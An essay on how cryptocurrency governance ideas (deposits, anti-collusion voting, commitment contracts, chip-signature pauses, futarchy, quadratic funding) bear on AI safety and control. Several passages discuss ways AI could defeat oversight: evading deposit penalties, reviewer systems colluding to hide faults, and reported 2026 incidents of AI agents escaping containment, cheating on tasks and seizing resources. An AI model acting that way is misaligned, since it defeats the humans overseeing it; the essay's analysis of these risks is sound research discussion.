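If the network destroyed a cheating validator's whole deposit of 32 ether and caught 90 per cent of cheats, cheating would cost 0.9 × 32 = 28.8 ether on average. A validator would therefore lose money, on average, on any fraud that brought in less. The calculation works only if the validator cares about ether, the network can recognise the fraud and the penalty takes effect.

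A deposit might not deter an AI far more capable than its overseers. The AI could copy itself or pay people to act for it, which would make it hard to tell whom to punish. Many of the worst things it could do, such as quietly giving misleading safety advice, would leave no evidence comparable to a pair of conflicting signatures. Some AIs might value tokens only as a means to something else. And if an AI expected to gain control over a whole economy, no deposit it could afford would be large enough to stop it.

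Overseers also can't assume that the AI will leave the enforcement system alone. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, Nate Soares (So8res) and Sabien (2026) recount how AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. These incidents show that containment can fail with existing AI systems. They don't prove that an AI could overpower a blockchain that runs on thousands of separate computers, which is much harder than breaking out of one company's systems.

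The IQ comparison is also flawed, because Ethereum's simple rules don't govern clever people on their own. Validators watch one another, and when The DAO's code failed, Ethereum's developers and users changed the ledger. In effect, people with an IQ of 150 were policing each other with the help of simple rules. Humans overseeing a machine with an IQ of 6,000 would have nobody as capable as the machine to call on, unless they could trust other machines.

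The essay drew similar objections on LessWrong, where Emerson Spartz of the nonprofit Nonlinear reposted it in 2021. He also offered $100 for any post that applied ideas from cryptocurrency to existential risk and received at least 25 upvotes. One reader doubted that controlling AI had to involve a simple and unchangeable system, since an AI's objective need not be either. Another replied that humanity was the simple system when compared with a superintelligence. That reply preserves the comparison but weakens it, because people can change their minds and correct their instructions as long as the machine does not prevent it.

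Other readers were more interested in what cryptocurrency might do for AI systems. Banks and payment companies ask customers for identity documents and set puzzles to keep automated programs out. One commenter pointed out that a clever enough script could earn and trade cryptocurrency, or even hire people with it, without these checks. Another thought any online payment service would serve just as well, although cryptocurrency might make such payments harder to block. The first commenter was unsure how much this mattered, because a self-improving AI might take over the ordinary financial system just as easily. A third reader thought cryptocurrency's experiments with quadratic voting and public goods funding could help, since avoiding an AI catastrophe depends partly on getting people to coordinate.

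### Votes that nobody can sell

Deposits deter individual validators much better than they deter large groups. Validators who together hold most of the deposits can keep transactions they dislike out of the ledger without signing two conflicting versions, so the network never fines them. Buterin addressed this weakness in "On Collusion" (2019), arguing that schemes meant to give people more equal power than one vote per dollar are especially easy to corrupt with side payments.

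In quadratic voting, for example, one vote on an issue costs a voter one credit, two votes cost four, three cost nine, and so on, which makes it increasingly expensive for one person to dominate a decision. Ten votes would cost a single voter 100 credits. But if she persuades nine friends to cast one vote each alongside her own, the ten votes cost 10 credits in total, leaving 90 for the group to share.

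The older remedy for vote buying is the secret ballot. Imagine that Mallory, a member of a club of ten that holds $1,000, asks the club to send her $500. She needs six votes and has only her own, so she offers $30 each to five other members, spending $150 to gain $500. On an ordinary blockchain everybody can see how each token voted, so Mallory can check that Ann voted as agreed before paying her. If the votes are secret, Ann can take the money and vote against the proposal. Mallory has no reason to pay her, because Ann can't prove how she voted.

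Encrypting the ballots is not enough, because Ann could help Mallory to decode hers. In 2019 Buterin proposed a design that deals with this, called minimal anti-collusion infrastructure, or MACI. Each voter has a secret key for signing ballots and can replace it at any time with an encrypted message. Ann replaces her key, then uses the old one to sign a ballot in favour of the $500 and shows it to Mallory. Mallory can confirm that the ballot is on the blockchain, but she can't tell whether it counts.

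An operator decrypts all the messages and publishes the total with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the total is correct without revealing anything else. The operator therefore can't lie about the result, but it can still read every ballot, and a corrupt operator could tell Mallory how Ann really voted.

### Can AI systems keep each other honest?

People who want to use powerful AI without trusting it face a similar problem. They might ask one system to write a program and several others to look for hidden faults in it. This fails if the reviewers agree not to report the faults. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler argued that people can easily prevent such collusion. It becomes harder as the systems differ more in their design, knowledge and training, and when some of them are rewarded for criticising others. It is also harder when they can't communicate freely or remember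 past dealings, and when any one of them can ruin the plan by reporting it.

If five reviewers each have a 60 per cent chance of reporting a hidden fault and decide independently, the chance that none reports it is 0.4⁵, or about 1 per cent. If they are copies that always decide alike, the chance is 40 per cent, the same as with one reviewer.

Much of the argument is therefore about whether very capable systems can be independent. In "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022), Yudkowsky expected that sufficiently intelligent agents would reason about one another's code and so could act as a single agent, even while people tried to play them off against each other. Buterin had recommended the same kind of cooperation to DAOs. Limiting communication would not prevent it, because a reviewer that knows the others think as it does can work out what they will do without secret messages. Using very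 different systems might prevent it.

Both sides can cite the events of summer 2026. Yudkowsky and colleagues draw on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who compared successive groups of escaped AI agents to secret civilisations. The agents cooperated to cheat on tasks and gain resources and internet access, debated among themselves and chose leaders. Drexler's critics can reasonably take this as proof that AI agents will organise against their instructions without human encouragement. But agents at one company probably share a model or have similar training, and these agents could talk to each other, so Drexler's precautions were largely missing. The incidents suggest that companies don't take such precautions by default. A company with one excellent model has little commercial reason to check it with a variety of weaker ones.

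### Promises that code enforces

Collusion resistance works by making certain promises impossible to prove, whereas commitment devices let people bind themselves in a way that others can check. A smart contract is a natural commitment device because nobody can stop it from carrying out its terms.

Suppose two AI companies can each race or slow down. If both slow down, each gets a benefit of 3, and if both race, each gets 1. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets nothing. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up worse off than if both had slowed down. Now suppose each puts a deposit worth 2 into a contract that destroys it if the company races. Racing against a rival that slows down now brings 4 − 2 = 2, less than the 3 from slowing down too. Racing against a rival that races brings 1 − 2 = −1, less than the 0 from slowing down. Each company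 now does better by slowing down, whatever the other does.

The contract depends on information about whether a company is racing, and a program on a blockchain has no access to what happens inside a data centre. Somebody has to inspect the companies and report truthfully, so the difficulty shifts from keeping promises to checking whether they were kept. Commitments work more easily among software agents that trade on the blockchain itself, because all the relevant information is available to the contract.

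Agents of that kind interested the speakers at the Zuzalu workshop in 2023. The organisers were interested in combining such commitments with functional decision theory, in which an agent chooses as if it were also deciding what every similar agent will do. An agent that relies on decision theory alone must understand how its partner thinks, whereas one that uses a smart contract only has to read the contract. Xinyuan Sun, one of the speakers, and five co-authors followed this up later that year in "Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices". They pointed out that automated traders on blockchains already use commitments with millions of dollars at stake, and that other traders attack them. They urged AI researchers to test ideas for cooperation against the same kinds of attack.

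Commitments can also make things worse. Suppose two agents have $100 to divide and lose it all if they can't agree. If one first commits, publicly and irreversibly, to refuse anything less than $90, the other can get at most $10. Each agent therefore has a reason to commit as early as possible, perhaps before it understands the situation, and if both commit to demanding $90, both get nothing. Daniel Kokotajlo called this danger the commitment races problem in 2019.

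AI reviewers could use the same commitment devices to collude. Each might put up a deposit that it would lose if anyone reported a fault they had agreed to hide. Buterin stressed in "Coordination, Good and Bad" (2020) that cooperation among a few people can harm everyone else. The practical problem is how to let rivals commit to restraint without giving the same power to AI systems that are supposed to check each other.

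### From Moloch to MolochDAO

The most visible idea that cryptocurrency took from the rationalists came from an essay about failures of cooperation. In "Meditations on Moloch" (2014), Alexander borrowed the god Moloch from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl* as a name for competition that forces everyone to give up something they value. One example is a lake with a thousand fish farms. Each farm would earn $1,000 a month in clean water, but each farm's pollution lowers every farm's monthly income by $1, so without filters they all earn nothing. A filter costs $300 a month, so if every farm uses one, each earns $700. A farmer who then switches off his filter earns $999, while everyone else drops to $699. Others do the same to keep up, and the lake ends up polluted.

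The programmer Ameen Soleimani and several collaborators started MolochDAO in early 2019 because all Ethereum companies needed better shared software, but each preferred that another company pay for it. Members put ether into a common fund and voted on grants. During a waiting period after each vote, members who had not supported the grant could leave with their share of the money. The founders called this right ragequit.

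If six members of a ten-person club with $1,000 approve a $400 grant to a friend, the other four can each take their $100 and leave. The six supporters then have to pay for the whole grant from the remaining $600. Members who don't notice the vote in time don't get this protection, so the rule works best in small groups that pay attention. Buterin and the Ethereum Foundation each contributed 1,000 ether in 2019.

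MolochDAO's founders accepted Alexander's account of the problem but not his solution. He thought human values would survive in the long run only if something powerful enough to stop the competition took charge, and he hoped it would be a superintelligence that shared those values. MolochDAO instead relied on many people who agreed to common rules and were free to leave. Buterin and Alexander argued about much the same choice in 2026.

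### Defence first: d/acc and the soft pause

Buterin set out his approach to dangerous technology in "My Techno-Optimism" in November 2023. He called it d/acc, a play on "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, whose supporters want technology to advance as fast as possible. The *d* can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wanted to speed up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them, ahead of those that make attack or control easier. His examples included vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools that help people judge whether a claim is true. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) admired how Buterin combined ideas that people often treat as opposed, such as going faster and maximising safety.

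Pandemic defence shows why the idea appeals to people who distrust central authority. Suppose each person infected with a new virus passes it to three others. If cleaner air and better masks prevent 70 per cent of these infections, each case leads to only 0.9 new ones and the outbreak dies away. This works whether the virus came from a bat, a terrorist or an AI, and no government has to decide in advance whom to keep under surveillance.

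The main objection is that defence may lose. Protecting a country against an engineered virus takes years of building and manufacturing, while an attacker may need only one success. Some technologies, such as AI that finds security flaws, help both attackers and defenders. If a superintelligent AI could invent weapons nobody had imagined, no amount of ordinary preparation would be sure to stop it.

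Buterin answered part of this in July 2025 in his response to *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and others in which superhuman AI arrives by 2027 and leads to either utopia or extinction by 2030. He objected that the scenario gave the AI astonishing new powers of attack but left humanity's defences much as they are now (reposted on LessWrong by Kokotajlo, 2025, as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*). He argued that taking over the world becomes much harder if defenders also have good AI. This is a fair criticism, but it depends on defenders adopting better tools in time. The argument also gave him a reason to spread advanced AI more widely, since a world with a single leading AI would have fewer independent defenders.

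In his March talk *AI With Us, Not Without Us*, Buterin (2026) criticised a vision he associated with large AI companies, in which enormous, nearly identical data centres automate everything as fast as possible. He wanted AI to be a "bicycle for the mind" that helps people go further under their own power.

Even so, Buterin has proposed a way to slow AI down. In "d/acc: One Year Later" (January 2025), he suggested holding AI companies and users liable for the harm they cause. If that proved too weak, he favoured a soft pause, which would cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two at a critical moment, to give humanity time to prepare. The pause would apply to industrial-scale AI hardware, not consumer devices.

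Each industrial AI chip would contain a small tamper-resistant module that lets it run only if it receives digital signatures every week from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. If any body refused to sign, the chips would stop. The same signatures would work for every chip, so the bodies could not stop one country's chips while secretly keeping another's running. Buterin suggested that the modules could also require proof that the signatures had appeared on a public blockchain. The design uses cryptography to prevent a corrupt bargain, much as MACI does.

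Buterin's plan is one of the most concrete to come out of the exchange between the two fields, but chips already in use don't have the modules. Manufacturers would have to install them years before a crisis, and governments with talented engineers would try to remove them. Each of the three bodies could halt much of the world's AI by not signing. Requiring three signatures protects people from officials who want to let a favourite continue, but not from one who stops everybody for a bad reason. A pause would also gain less time if researchers found ways to train powerful systems on far fewer chips.

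### Plan C

By 2026 Buterin and Alexander were disagreeing directly about who should build powerful AI. In July 2026, on his current blog, Astral Codex Ten, Alexander presented a plan by Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project for getting through the arrival of superintelligence. *Introducing Plan A* (2026) called it a wish list, not another prediction. That autumn he used "Plan A" more broadly, for all efforts to bring about a global pause, and "Plan C" for what to do if there isn't one.

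Under Plan C, as Buterin summarised it, the AI companies that take seriously the risk of losing control of AI should get as far ahead of the others as they can. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they should agree among themselves to pause and use their lead to make one system safe. They should release it just before less careful companies catch up.

Alexander set this out while arguing against what he called SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), the view that careful companies must stop even if their rivals carry on, worried employees must quit even if they work on safety, and worried countries must restrict AI even if others don't. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, summarised his reasoning before disputing it. Alexander thought that a global pause would be best and that people should work for it. But he argued that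 it probably won't happen, so many of the futures in which humanity survives are ones where careful companies are in the lead. If those companies stop on their own, they improve the chance of a pause slightly at most, and they give up their lead, which is the fallback if there is no pause.

The disagreement depends on how much SURA would raise the chance of a global pause and how much it would lower humanity's chance of surviving without one. As a rough example, suppose a pause has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and humanity has a 90 per cent chance of surviving with a pause and a 50 per cent chance without one if careful companies lead. The overall chance of survival is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5, or 54 per cent. If SURA doubles the chance of a pause to 20 per cent but lowers the chance of surviving without one to 40 per cent, the overall chance falls to 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.4, or 50 per cent.

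The answer changes under a more pessimistic view of the fallback. If the chance of surviving without a pause is only 10 per cent, and SURA lowers it to 8 per cent, the total chance of survival rises from 18 per cent to about 24 per cent. These invented numbers illustrate why Alexander said that SURA makes most sense to people who think that making superintelligence safe under race conditions is nearly hopeless. He also gave other reasons that might support it, including a belief that racing is simply wrong.

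Mowshowitz agreed that Alexander's best point was that people must prepare in case a global pause fails. He doubted that SURA, in moderation, would damage the fallback at all. Employees who quit and explain why can alert the public and governments, which may help whichever plan the world ends up with. He also thought that people need a very good reason to keep building something that might kill everyone.

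Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, objected that Alexander had chosen the weakest version of a unilateral pause. A company could pause on its own terms, move its researchers to safety and product work, and start again if nobody followed, which would risk only a limited part of its lead. Irving saw a difficulty even in this version, because a company that promises to restart or stop depending on what its rivals do must act on ambiguous evidence about them, which companies rarely do well.

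Buterin's reply, which he published on 28 November with only medium confidence in his argument, was more about ethics than probabilities. He had admired Alexander's essays from the 2010s for the principle that people should act in ways that would make the world better if everybody did. One of these essays contrasts honest debate, which favours whoever is right, with violence, which serves good and bad people equally well. Buterin argued that trying to win a race to superintelligence is like violence in this respect, because every group believes it is the good one, so a rule that lets the good side race lets every side race. He thought that many AI thinkers in the San Francisco Bay Area had moved from seeking large coalitions to trusting small ones. He granted that Alexander's plan was more thoughtful than openly nationalist calls for America to win, but he found the two almost identical in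 practice.

He warned that several companies might adopt Plan C at once, according to EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026). Each would see the others' speed or weaker safeguards as a threat, and companies that all called themselves careful would end up racing one another. In terms of the calculation above, Plan C would then lower the chance of survival it was meant to protect. He also doubted promises to share the benefits of superintelligence. EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026) reported that he expected such programmes to favour citizens of the company's own country, leaving most of the world without an enforceable claim.

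Alexander replied that he had repeatedly named a mutual pause as his first choice, yet had been treated as if he preferred a race. His second choice was a pause among the careful companies, and he accepted that they might fail to agree on one. He denied that good people must surrender when bargaining fails. In the passage that Pace quoted, he compared the careful companies to Ukraine, which he said should not lay down its arms just because war is evil. He also compared them to countries that would welcome nuclear disarmament but won't give up their weapons while their enemies keep them.

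Pace offered a different comparison, in which drug cartels in Mexico are preparing to overthrow the government and a second armed group plans to seize power first, arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. A government that defeated the cartels would not reward the second group. The two men's examples differ in what the well-meaning side does to bystanders. Ukraine's army threatens the country that invaded it, whereas a company building superintelligence puts everyone at risk if its safety work fails, including people who never agreed to the race. Alexander's nuclear example is closer to the company's situation, but nuclear powers can keep their weapons without using them, while a company following Plan C intends to release its AI.

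His case is still strongest on what happens if the less careful companies carry on, which is where Buterin's is weakest. Buterin's answer was to spread defensive AI widely and to support companies that publish their model weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. He said that open weights reduce the power of a few closed companies. Open weights also give the model to people who want to misuse it, so his position, like d/acc, depends on defenders using AI better than attackers do.

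Buterin made one suggestion that might suit both men, a "transparent sandbox" in which the weights of a powerful model would be physically split between countries so that no organisation held the complete set. A careful company that accepted this could show its rivals that it was unable to run the model alone, which would make a promise to pause easier to believe. But it would lose the power to act quickly by itself if a less careful rival were about to release something dangerous, and Plan C is mainly meant to secure that power.

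## Field trials of token voting, quadratic funding and decision markets

Cryptocurrency projects have tried many of the governance ideas that Buterin and others wrote about. Hundreds of DAOs decide by token vote, the crowdfunding platform Gitcoin has used quadratic funding since 2019, and a few groups let betting markets make decisions. Most of the sums are small compared with a government's budget, but participants can make money by cheating, which is rarely true in laboratory experiments on voting. These trials are therefore a good test of which designs resist cheating.

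### Who votes in a DAO

*Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (2022) explains that in Compound, Uniswap and ENS, which are DAOs on Ethereum, a token counts as a vote only after its holder assigns it to a delegate. Delegation lets people who have no time to read proposals give their votes to someone who does.

It also gives a few voters a large share of the votes. *Systematizing DAO Governance* (Madhwal, Lebedev and colleagues, 2026) collected data on 54 DAOs. In the median DAO, recent votes used about 4.3 per cent of all tokens. Among the 52 DAOs with figures for individual delegates, the largest delegate held a median of 42 per cent of the delegated votes, and the ten largest held 98 per cent.

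Many DAOs set a quorum, a minimum number of votes for a decision to count. This stops someone with few votes from passing a proposal when hardly anyone else votes, but it gives less protection where one delegate has enough votes to meet the quorum alone. One delegate could do so in 24 of the 38 DAOs for which Madhwal and colleagues could calculate this, and in 14 of the 23 that had been active recently. In 11 other DAOs, the quorum was larger than all the delegated votes together, so no proposal could pass until more holders delegated.

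These figures describe what large delegates could do. A delegate who meets the quorum alone may still lose the vote, and the data do not show whether the biggest delegates work together. Control by insiders seems less common. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 872 DAOs in which founders, developers and other insiders had enough votes, on average, to decide alone in 7.54 per cent of them, or about 66. It also cites a finding that the people who manage proposals beat the market by 9.5 per cent when they traded on inside knowledge.

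Token holders may have good reason not to vote. A former head of growth at the Arbitrum DAO wrote in *AI Alignment Has Two Problems. The Field Is Only Solving One* that only about 10 per cent took part there because most holders correctly expected to be ignored. Weiss (2026), in *Crypto's most controversial governance idea is making a comeback*, quotes Ali Yahya of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who thinks the past ten years have shown that "direct democracy is a bad idea". That seems the wrong lesson to draw from organisations where one delegate often holds two-fifths of the active votes. Weiss compares most DAOs to public companies, which they resemble much more closely than direct democracies.

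### How an attacker bought Beanstalk for a few seconds

Beanstalk was an Ethereum project that issued a coin meant to stay worth one dollar. Anyone who deposited money in the project received votes immediately. An emergency rule let a two-thirds majority carry out a proposal one day after it was submitted.

On 16 April 2022 an attacker submitted one proposal to send Beanstalk's assets to the attacker and another to donate $250,000 to Ukraine. The next day the attacker took out flash loans worth about $1 billion. Lenders ask for no security on a flash loan because the borrower must repay it within the same blockchain transaction, or the network cancels the whole transaction, including the loan.

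In a single transaction, the attacker deposited the borrowed money, received more than two-thirds of the votes, approved the proposal, collected the assets and repaid the loans. The code ran as written, as with The DAO in 2016. The attacker kept about $76 million, and Beanstalk lost about $182 million in all.

Counting votes by the tokens people held the day before would have stopped the attack, because nobody can hold a flash loan overnight. Many DAOs also use a timelock, a compulsory wait between approving a proposal and carrying it out. Madhwal and colleagues point out that a timelock helps only if somebody notices the danger and has the power to cancel the proposal. Beanstalk's members had a full day to read the attacker's proposal, and nobody stopped it. A curator like those developers proposed after the attack on The DAO could have cancelled it.

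### Quadratic funding and fake accounts

Zoë Hitzig, Buterin and the economist Glen Weyl proposed quadratic funding as a way to pay for public goods. *A Pattern Language for Blockchain Governance* (2022) describes the rule, which takes the square root of each gift to a project, adds the roots and squares the sum. If a hundred people give $1 each, the roots add up to 100 and the total is $10,000. If one person gives $100, the root is 10 and the total is $100. A matching fund pays the difference between this total and the gifts, which is $9,900 for the first project and nothing for the second.

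No sponsor can promise matches that grow this fast, so organisers fix the size of the pool and scale every project's match to fit. With a pool of $1,000, the project with a hundred supporters gets all of it.

Now suppose the person who gave $100 to the second project owns it, and he instead gives $1 from each of a hundred accounts. The formula treats the two projects alike, so each gets $500 from the pool. He also gets his own $100 back, so he makes $500, less the cost of opening the accounts, and the honest project loses half its match. Researchers call this a Sybil attack.

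Quadratic voting, in which a holder's votes equal the square root of his tokens, has the same weakness. If opening an account costs $1 and an attacker puts one $1 token in each of 5,000 accounts, he gets 5,000 votes for $10,000. An honest holder with a single account would need $25 million of tokens to get the same number.

*Concave is the New Linear* (2026) estimates what such an attack would have cost in past votes at five large DAOs. Under quadratic voting, an attacker could have matched the honest side for $6,600 at ENS and $74,900 at Uniswap. With one vote per token, the same attacks would have cost about 1,500 and 4,000 times as much, respectively. These estimates replay old votes, and more people might vote against an attack they saw coming, but even a large increase in turnout would not close a gap of that size.

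Gitcoin deals with this by checking donors' identities. Donors give its Passport system evidence such as social media accounts, and can stake tokens to raise their score. *New Online Communities* (2023) warns that such checks work only as well as the proof of membership behind them. Identity checks also can't stop real people from agreeing to support one another's projects, so Gitcoin has used a version of the formula that gives less weight to donors who tend to give to the same projects.

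According to *Fair Decisions through Plurality* (2025), Gitcoin also relies on organisers to vet each project by hand before a round, and most rounds share out $50,000 to $200,000. *Cryptoeconomics and Tokenomics as Economics* (2024) concludes that Gitcoin gave up some decentralisation to make quadratic rules work.

By its own count, Gitcoin had given away more than $60 million by 2024. That shows donors and sponsors will use the system for years and that it can survive a lot of attempted fraud. It doesn't show whether the money did more good than it would have if a panel of experts had allocated it. For its spring 2025 round, Gitcoin offered $10,000 in prizes for computer models that predicted how much each project would receive. Gitcoin's *GG23 Predictive Funding Challenge Retrospective* suggests that a big gap between predicted and actual funding could be a sign of manipulation. It could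 equally mean that donors had information the models lacked.

### MetaDAO's decision markets

Hanson's *Futarchy* explains how betting markets would choose a country's policies. Elected representatives define a measure of national welfare, and traders bet on what it will be if a proposed policy passes and if it fails. The policy becomes law if the market forecast of welfare is clearly higher with it than without it. Bets on the outcome that doesn't happen are called off and refunded.

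Hanson's main evidence is that markets forecast well. Racetrack odds were more accurate than racing experts, and betting among Hewlett Packard's staff was more accurate than the company's own forecasts of printer sales. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* recounts that in June 2025 many experts dismissed the chance of an American strike on Iran's nuclear programme in a week when markets put it at 58 per cent, and the strike happened. But predicting a policy's effects is harder than predicting an event, because nobody sees what would have happened without the policy.

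MetaDAO, which opened on the Solana blockchain in November 2023, uses the price of its own token, META, in place of national welfare. Each proposal opens two markets in the token. Trades in one count only if the proposal passes, and trades in the other count only if it fails. Someone who thinks META would be worth $110 if the proposal passed can buy at $105 in the pass market, and gets the money back if it fails. After several days, a program compares the average prices in the two markets and passes or rejects the proposal accordingly.

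The best-known attempt to manipulate MetaDAO's decision markets came from Ben Hawkins of the Solana Foundation, who proposed buying $50,000 worth of META from the treasury. He put $250,000 into the pass market to push its price up, but the proposal still failed. This account comes from MetaDAO's founder, in a podcast summarised in Solana Compass' *What is Futarchy?* Because the proposal failed, the program would have cancelled Hawkins's purchases, so the attempt probably cost him very little, and a determined attacker could have tried again. The episode is therefore weak evidence that rich people can't buy decisions, though it is often taken as proof.

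Traders also turned down offers from professional investors. In February 2024 the investment firm Pantera Capital offered to buy $50,000 of META at well below the market price, according to CoinDesk's *The Goal Is Number Go Up* (2024). Blockworks' *MetaDAO is making markets into its government* reports that traders rejected the offer. They later rejected a $6 million sale to investors after members complained about the discount, according to The Defiant's *MetaDAO Community Votes Against VC Discount in $6M OTC Deal*. MetaDAO had only about $1.8 million in cash at the time, so a wrong decision would have been costly. These were fairly easy questions for a market, since any trader can work out that selling tokens at a discount hurts existing holders.

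In March 2026, holders of the token of Ranger Finance, a trading company that had raised money through MetaDAO, accused it of misstating its 2025 revenue and proposed to take back its treasury. The proposal passed after three days of trading, and about $5 million was set aside for the holders. SolanaFloor's *Ranger Finance liquidation divides opinions on futarchic markets* reports that supporters thought the outcome showed that investors finally had some protection from founders who don't deliver. Critics thought impatient traders had shut down a young company that needed time, and that other founders would now stay away.

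The markets are still small. According to Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report*, MetaDAO hosted eight organisations at the end of 2025, and traders traded $3.6 million in its decision markets that quarter.

### Can a market be fooled?

*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, describes several ways to pass a bad proposal. In one, a proposer asks a DAO for $1 million for work it doesn't need. Sceptics think the token will be worth $0.98 if the proposal passes and $1.00 if it fails. The proposal passes only if the token's price in the "pass" market is 2 per cent higher than in the "fail" market, so the proposer offers to buy at $1.02 in the "pass" market and loses $0.04 on every token that traders sell him. If they sell him 10 million tokens, he loses $400,000 and gains $1 million. They would have to sell him 25 million to wipe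 out his profit, and many holders don't want to sell.

A reader who follows the dispute-resolution project Kleros disagreed. He had seen a similar proposal there, and he would have valued the token 5 to 10 per cent lower if it passed, because an organisation that pays one freeloader will probably pay others. If traders in the example thought the token would fall to $0.92, the proposer would lose $0.10 on each token, and sales of 10 million tokens would erase his profit. The market's safety therefore depends on how pessimistic its traders are about the organisation's future, which is hard to know before an attack.

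A deeper problem is that decision markets can recommend bad choices even when nobody cheats. Suppose a DAO tends to approve expensive marketing campaigns only when business is going well. Its token will be worth more when a campaign passes, but because business is good, and the campaign itself may waste money. A market that correctly predicts the token's price with and without approval will still recommend the campaign. One remedy is to decide some cases at random, which breaks the link between good news and approval. However, the DAO would then sometimes have to go against the market's recommendation, which few organisations would accept.

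The post's remedy is to have trusted people review proposals before trading starts, but those reviewers could block honest proposals or let their own through. *Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) raises a related worry that a few people may end up choosing what the market measures, even if members approve their choice in a routine vote.

### Optimism's side-by-side trial

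Optimism is a network built on top of Ethereum to make transactions cheaper. In 2025 it ran the best comparison so far between futarchy and a committee. A betting market and Optimism's Grants Council each chose five projects from the same list of 22, and each winner received 100,000 of Optimism's OP tokens. Forecasters in the market bet with play money. The grants were meant to attract deposits to the Superchain, a family of networks that share Optimism's software. Hanson advised on the design.

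Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* reports that organisers removed 4,122 suspected bots, which left 430 forecasters. The market's five picks and the council's top five had two projects in common. After 84 days, deposits in the market's picks had grown by about $32.5 million more than deposits in the council's. Most of the difference came from a single project, Balancer & Beets, which the council had ranked sixth, one point behind fifth place. The market's picks also included the worst performer in either group.

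Traders expected the market's five choices to bring in about $239 million, but the real figure was about $31 million. The traders were using play money, so they lost no real money when they were wrong, and the projects had a reason to bid up their own forecasts. Errors this large may not matter for picking winners from a list, since only the order counts, but they would matter a great deal for deciding whether to give the grants at all.

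A member of the Grants Council objected that it normally studies detailed plans but this time had little more than a list of names. The member had left some voting slots blank for that reason, and thought a random choice of projects would have been a better comparison. Optimism's organisers replied that the council had been free to run its usual process. Their follow-up, *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis*, compared projects on either side of the cutoff to examine whether the grants had caused the growth, but with only 22 projects, few were near the cutoff.

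The trial is weak evidence that a few hundred forecasters using play money can choose about as well as a committee with little information. The result is still interesting because almost nine in ten of the forecasters had never taken part in Optimism's governance.

AI safety has had one small trial of its own. Geodesic, a research startup, put nine project proposals on Manifold, a play-money betting site. It planned to pick the three with the best forecasts for a training programme in Cambridge that began in December 2025. Geodesic's *AI Safety Research Futarchy* lists the outcomes traders bet on, including whether a project would produce a LessWrong post with at least 50 upvotes, a paper at a leading conference and ten citations within a year. The last bets may not settle until September 2027.

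One reader worried that rewarding upvotes would teach people to chase them. Geodesic answered that it was only using them to choose among a few ideas, and that the researchers would gain nothing extra. That answer is fair for nine proposals but would be less convincing if a large funder chose projects this way every year. Upvotes and citations are also weak evidence of whether research makes AI safer, which may take many years to find out.

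### Paying for results afterwards

Judging whether a project was useful is often easier than predicting whether it will be. In 2014 Paul Christiano, who was then writing about effective altruism and later became a leading AI safety researcher, proposed certificates of impact. The next year he and Katja Grace tried the idea with a small fund that bought certificates for work people had already done.

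For example, an investor might give a researcher $5,000 to build a safety test in return for the certificate. If a charity decides a year later that the test was worth $8,000, it buys the certificate for that amount. If the test turns out to be useless, the investor loses the $5,000. The charity pays only for success, and investors who are good at spotting promising work make money.

In 2021, Optimism adopted the idea of paying afterwards, in a plan it developed with Buterin. By 2025 it had run four rounds and given out over $100 million, according to *Voting-Bloc Entropy* (2025). Members chose the voters through a web of trust, in which existing voters vouch for new ones. Optimism then planned to test whether randomly chosen voters would be less likely to vote in blocs.

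The Filecoin network ran prediction markets alongside its second round of retroactive public goods funding. *Resolving the Filecoin RetroPGF Round 2 Prediction Markets* reports that traders were much more willing to bet on which projects would be in the top tenth than on which would be in the bottom tenth. This is unfortunate because funders often most need warnings about weak projects.

Manifund brought certificates back to Alexander's circle in 2023, when it ran a small market for forecasting projects. Astral Codex Ten's *Impact market mini grants results* describes what the projects produced, including Manifolio, a tool that tells Manifold users how much of their money to bet. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten estimated that, excluding the shares founders had kept in their own projects, investors had paid $26,000 for between $21,000 and $31,000 of impact, so they roughly broke even. That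 is acceptable for a first trial but would not attract many people who wanted a profit.

Manifund also tried certificates for AI safety in 2023, when it let people invest in essays written for Open Philanthropy's contest on AI risk. Most of the AI safety money it has handled since has been ordinary donations, many of them chosen by individuals with budgets from donors.

Certificates can reward investors for backing projects that do more harm than good on average, which is a particular weakness in a field concerned with disasters. Suppose a project has an even chance of doing $20,000 of good or $50,000 of harm. On average it does $15,000 of harm. But a certificate can't be worth less than nothing, so an investor who pays $5,000 can expect to get $10,000 back on average. A funder can refuse to buy certificates for work that was reckless at the time, even if it turned out well. Investors then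 have to trust the funder's judgement in advance, though certificates were supposed to reduce the need for that trust.

### The S-process

The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives away far more AI safety money than any of these markets. Its own algorithm, the S-process, uses the opinions of a small group of people called recommenders to divide a budget among applicants, without tokens or bets.

Each recommender says how valuable an applicant's first dollars would be and how quickly that value falls as the applicant gets more. The table below shows two recommenders scoring three applicants. The first number in each cell is the value of the first $10,000, and the second is the value of the next $10,000.

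| Recommender | Applicant X | Applicant Y | Applicant Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 10, then 4 | 6, then 2 | 0, then 0 |
| Ben | 3, then 1 | 5, then 3 | 9, then 5 |

Suppose Ann and Ben each have $20,000 to give and take turns. Ann first gives $10,000 to X, which she scores at 10. Ben gives $10,000 to Z, which he scores at 9. Ann scores another $10,000 for X at only 4, so she gives her remaining money to Y. Ben gives his to Z again, his best remaining choice at 5. X and Y end up with $10,000 each and Z with $20,000.

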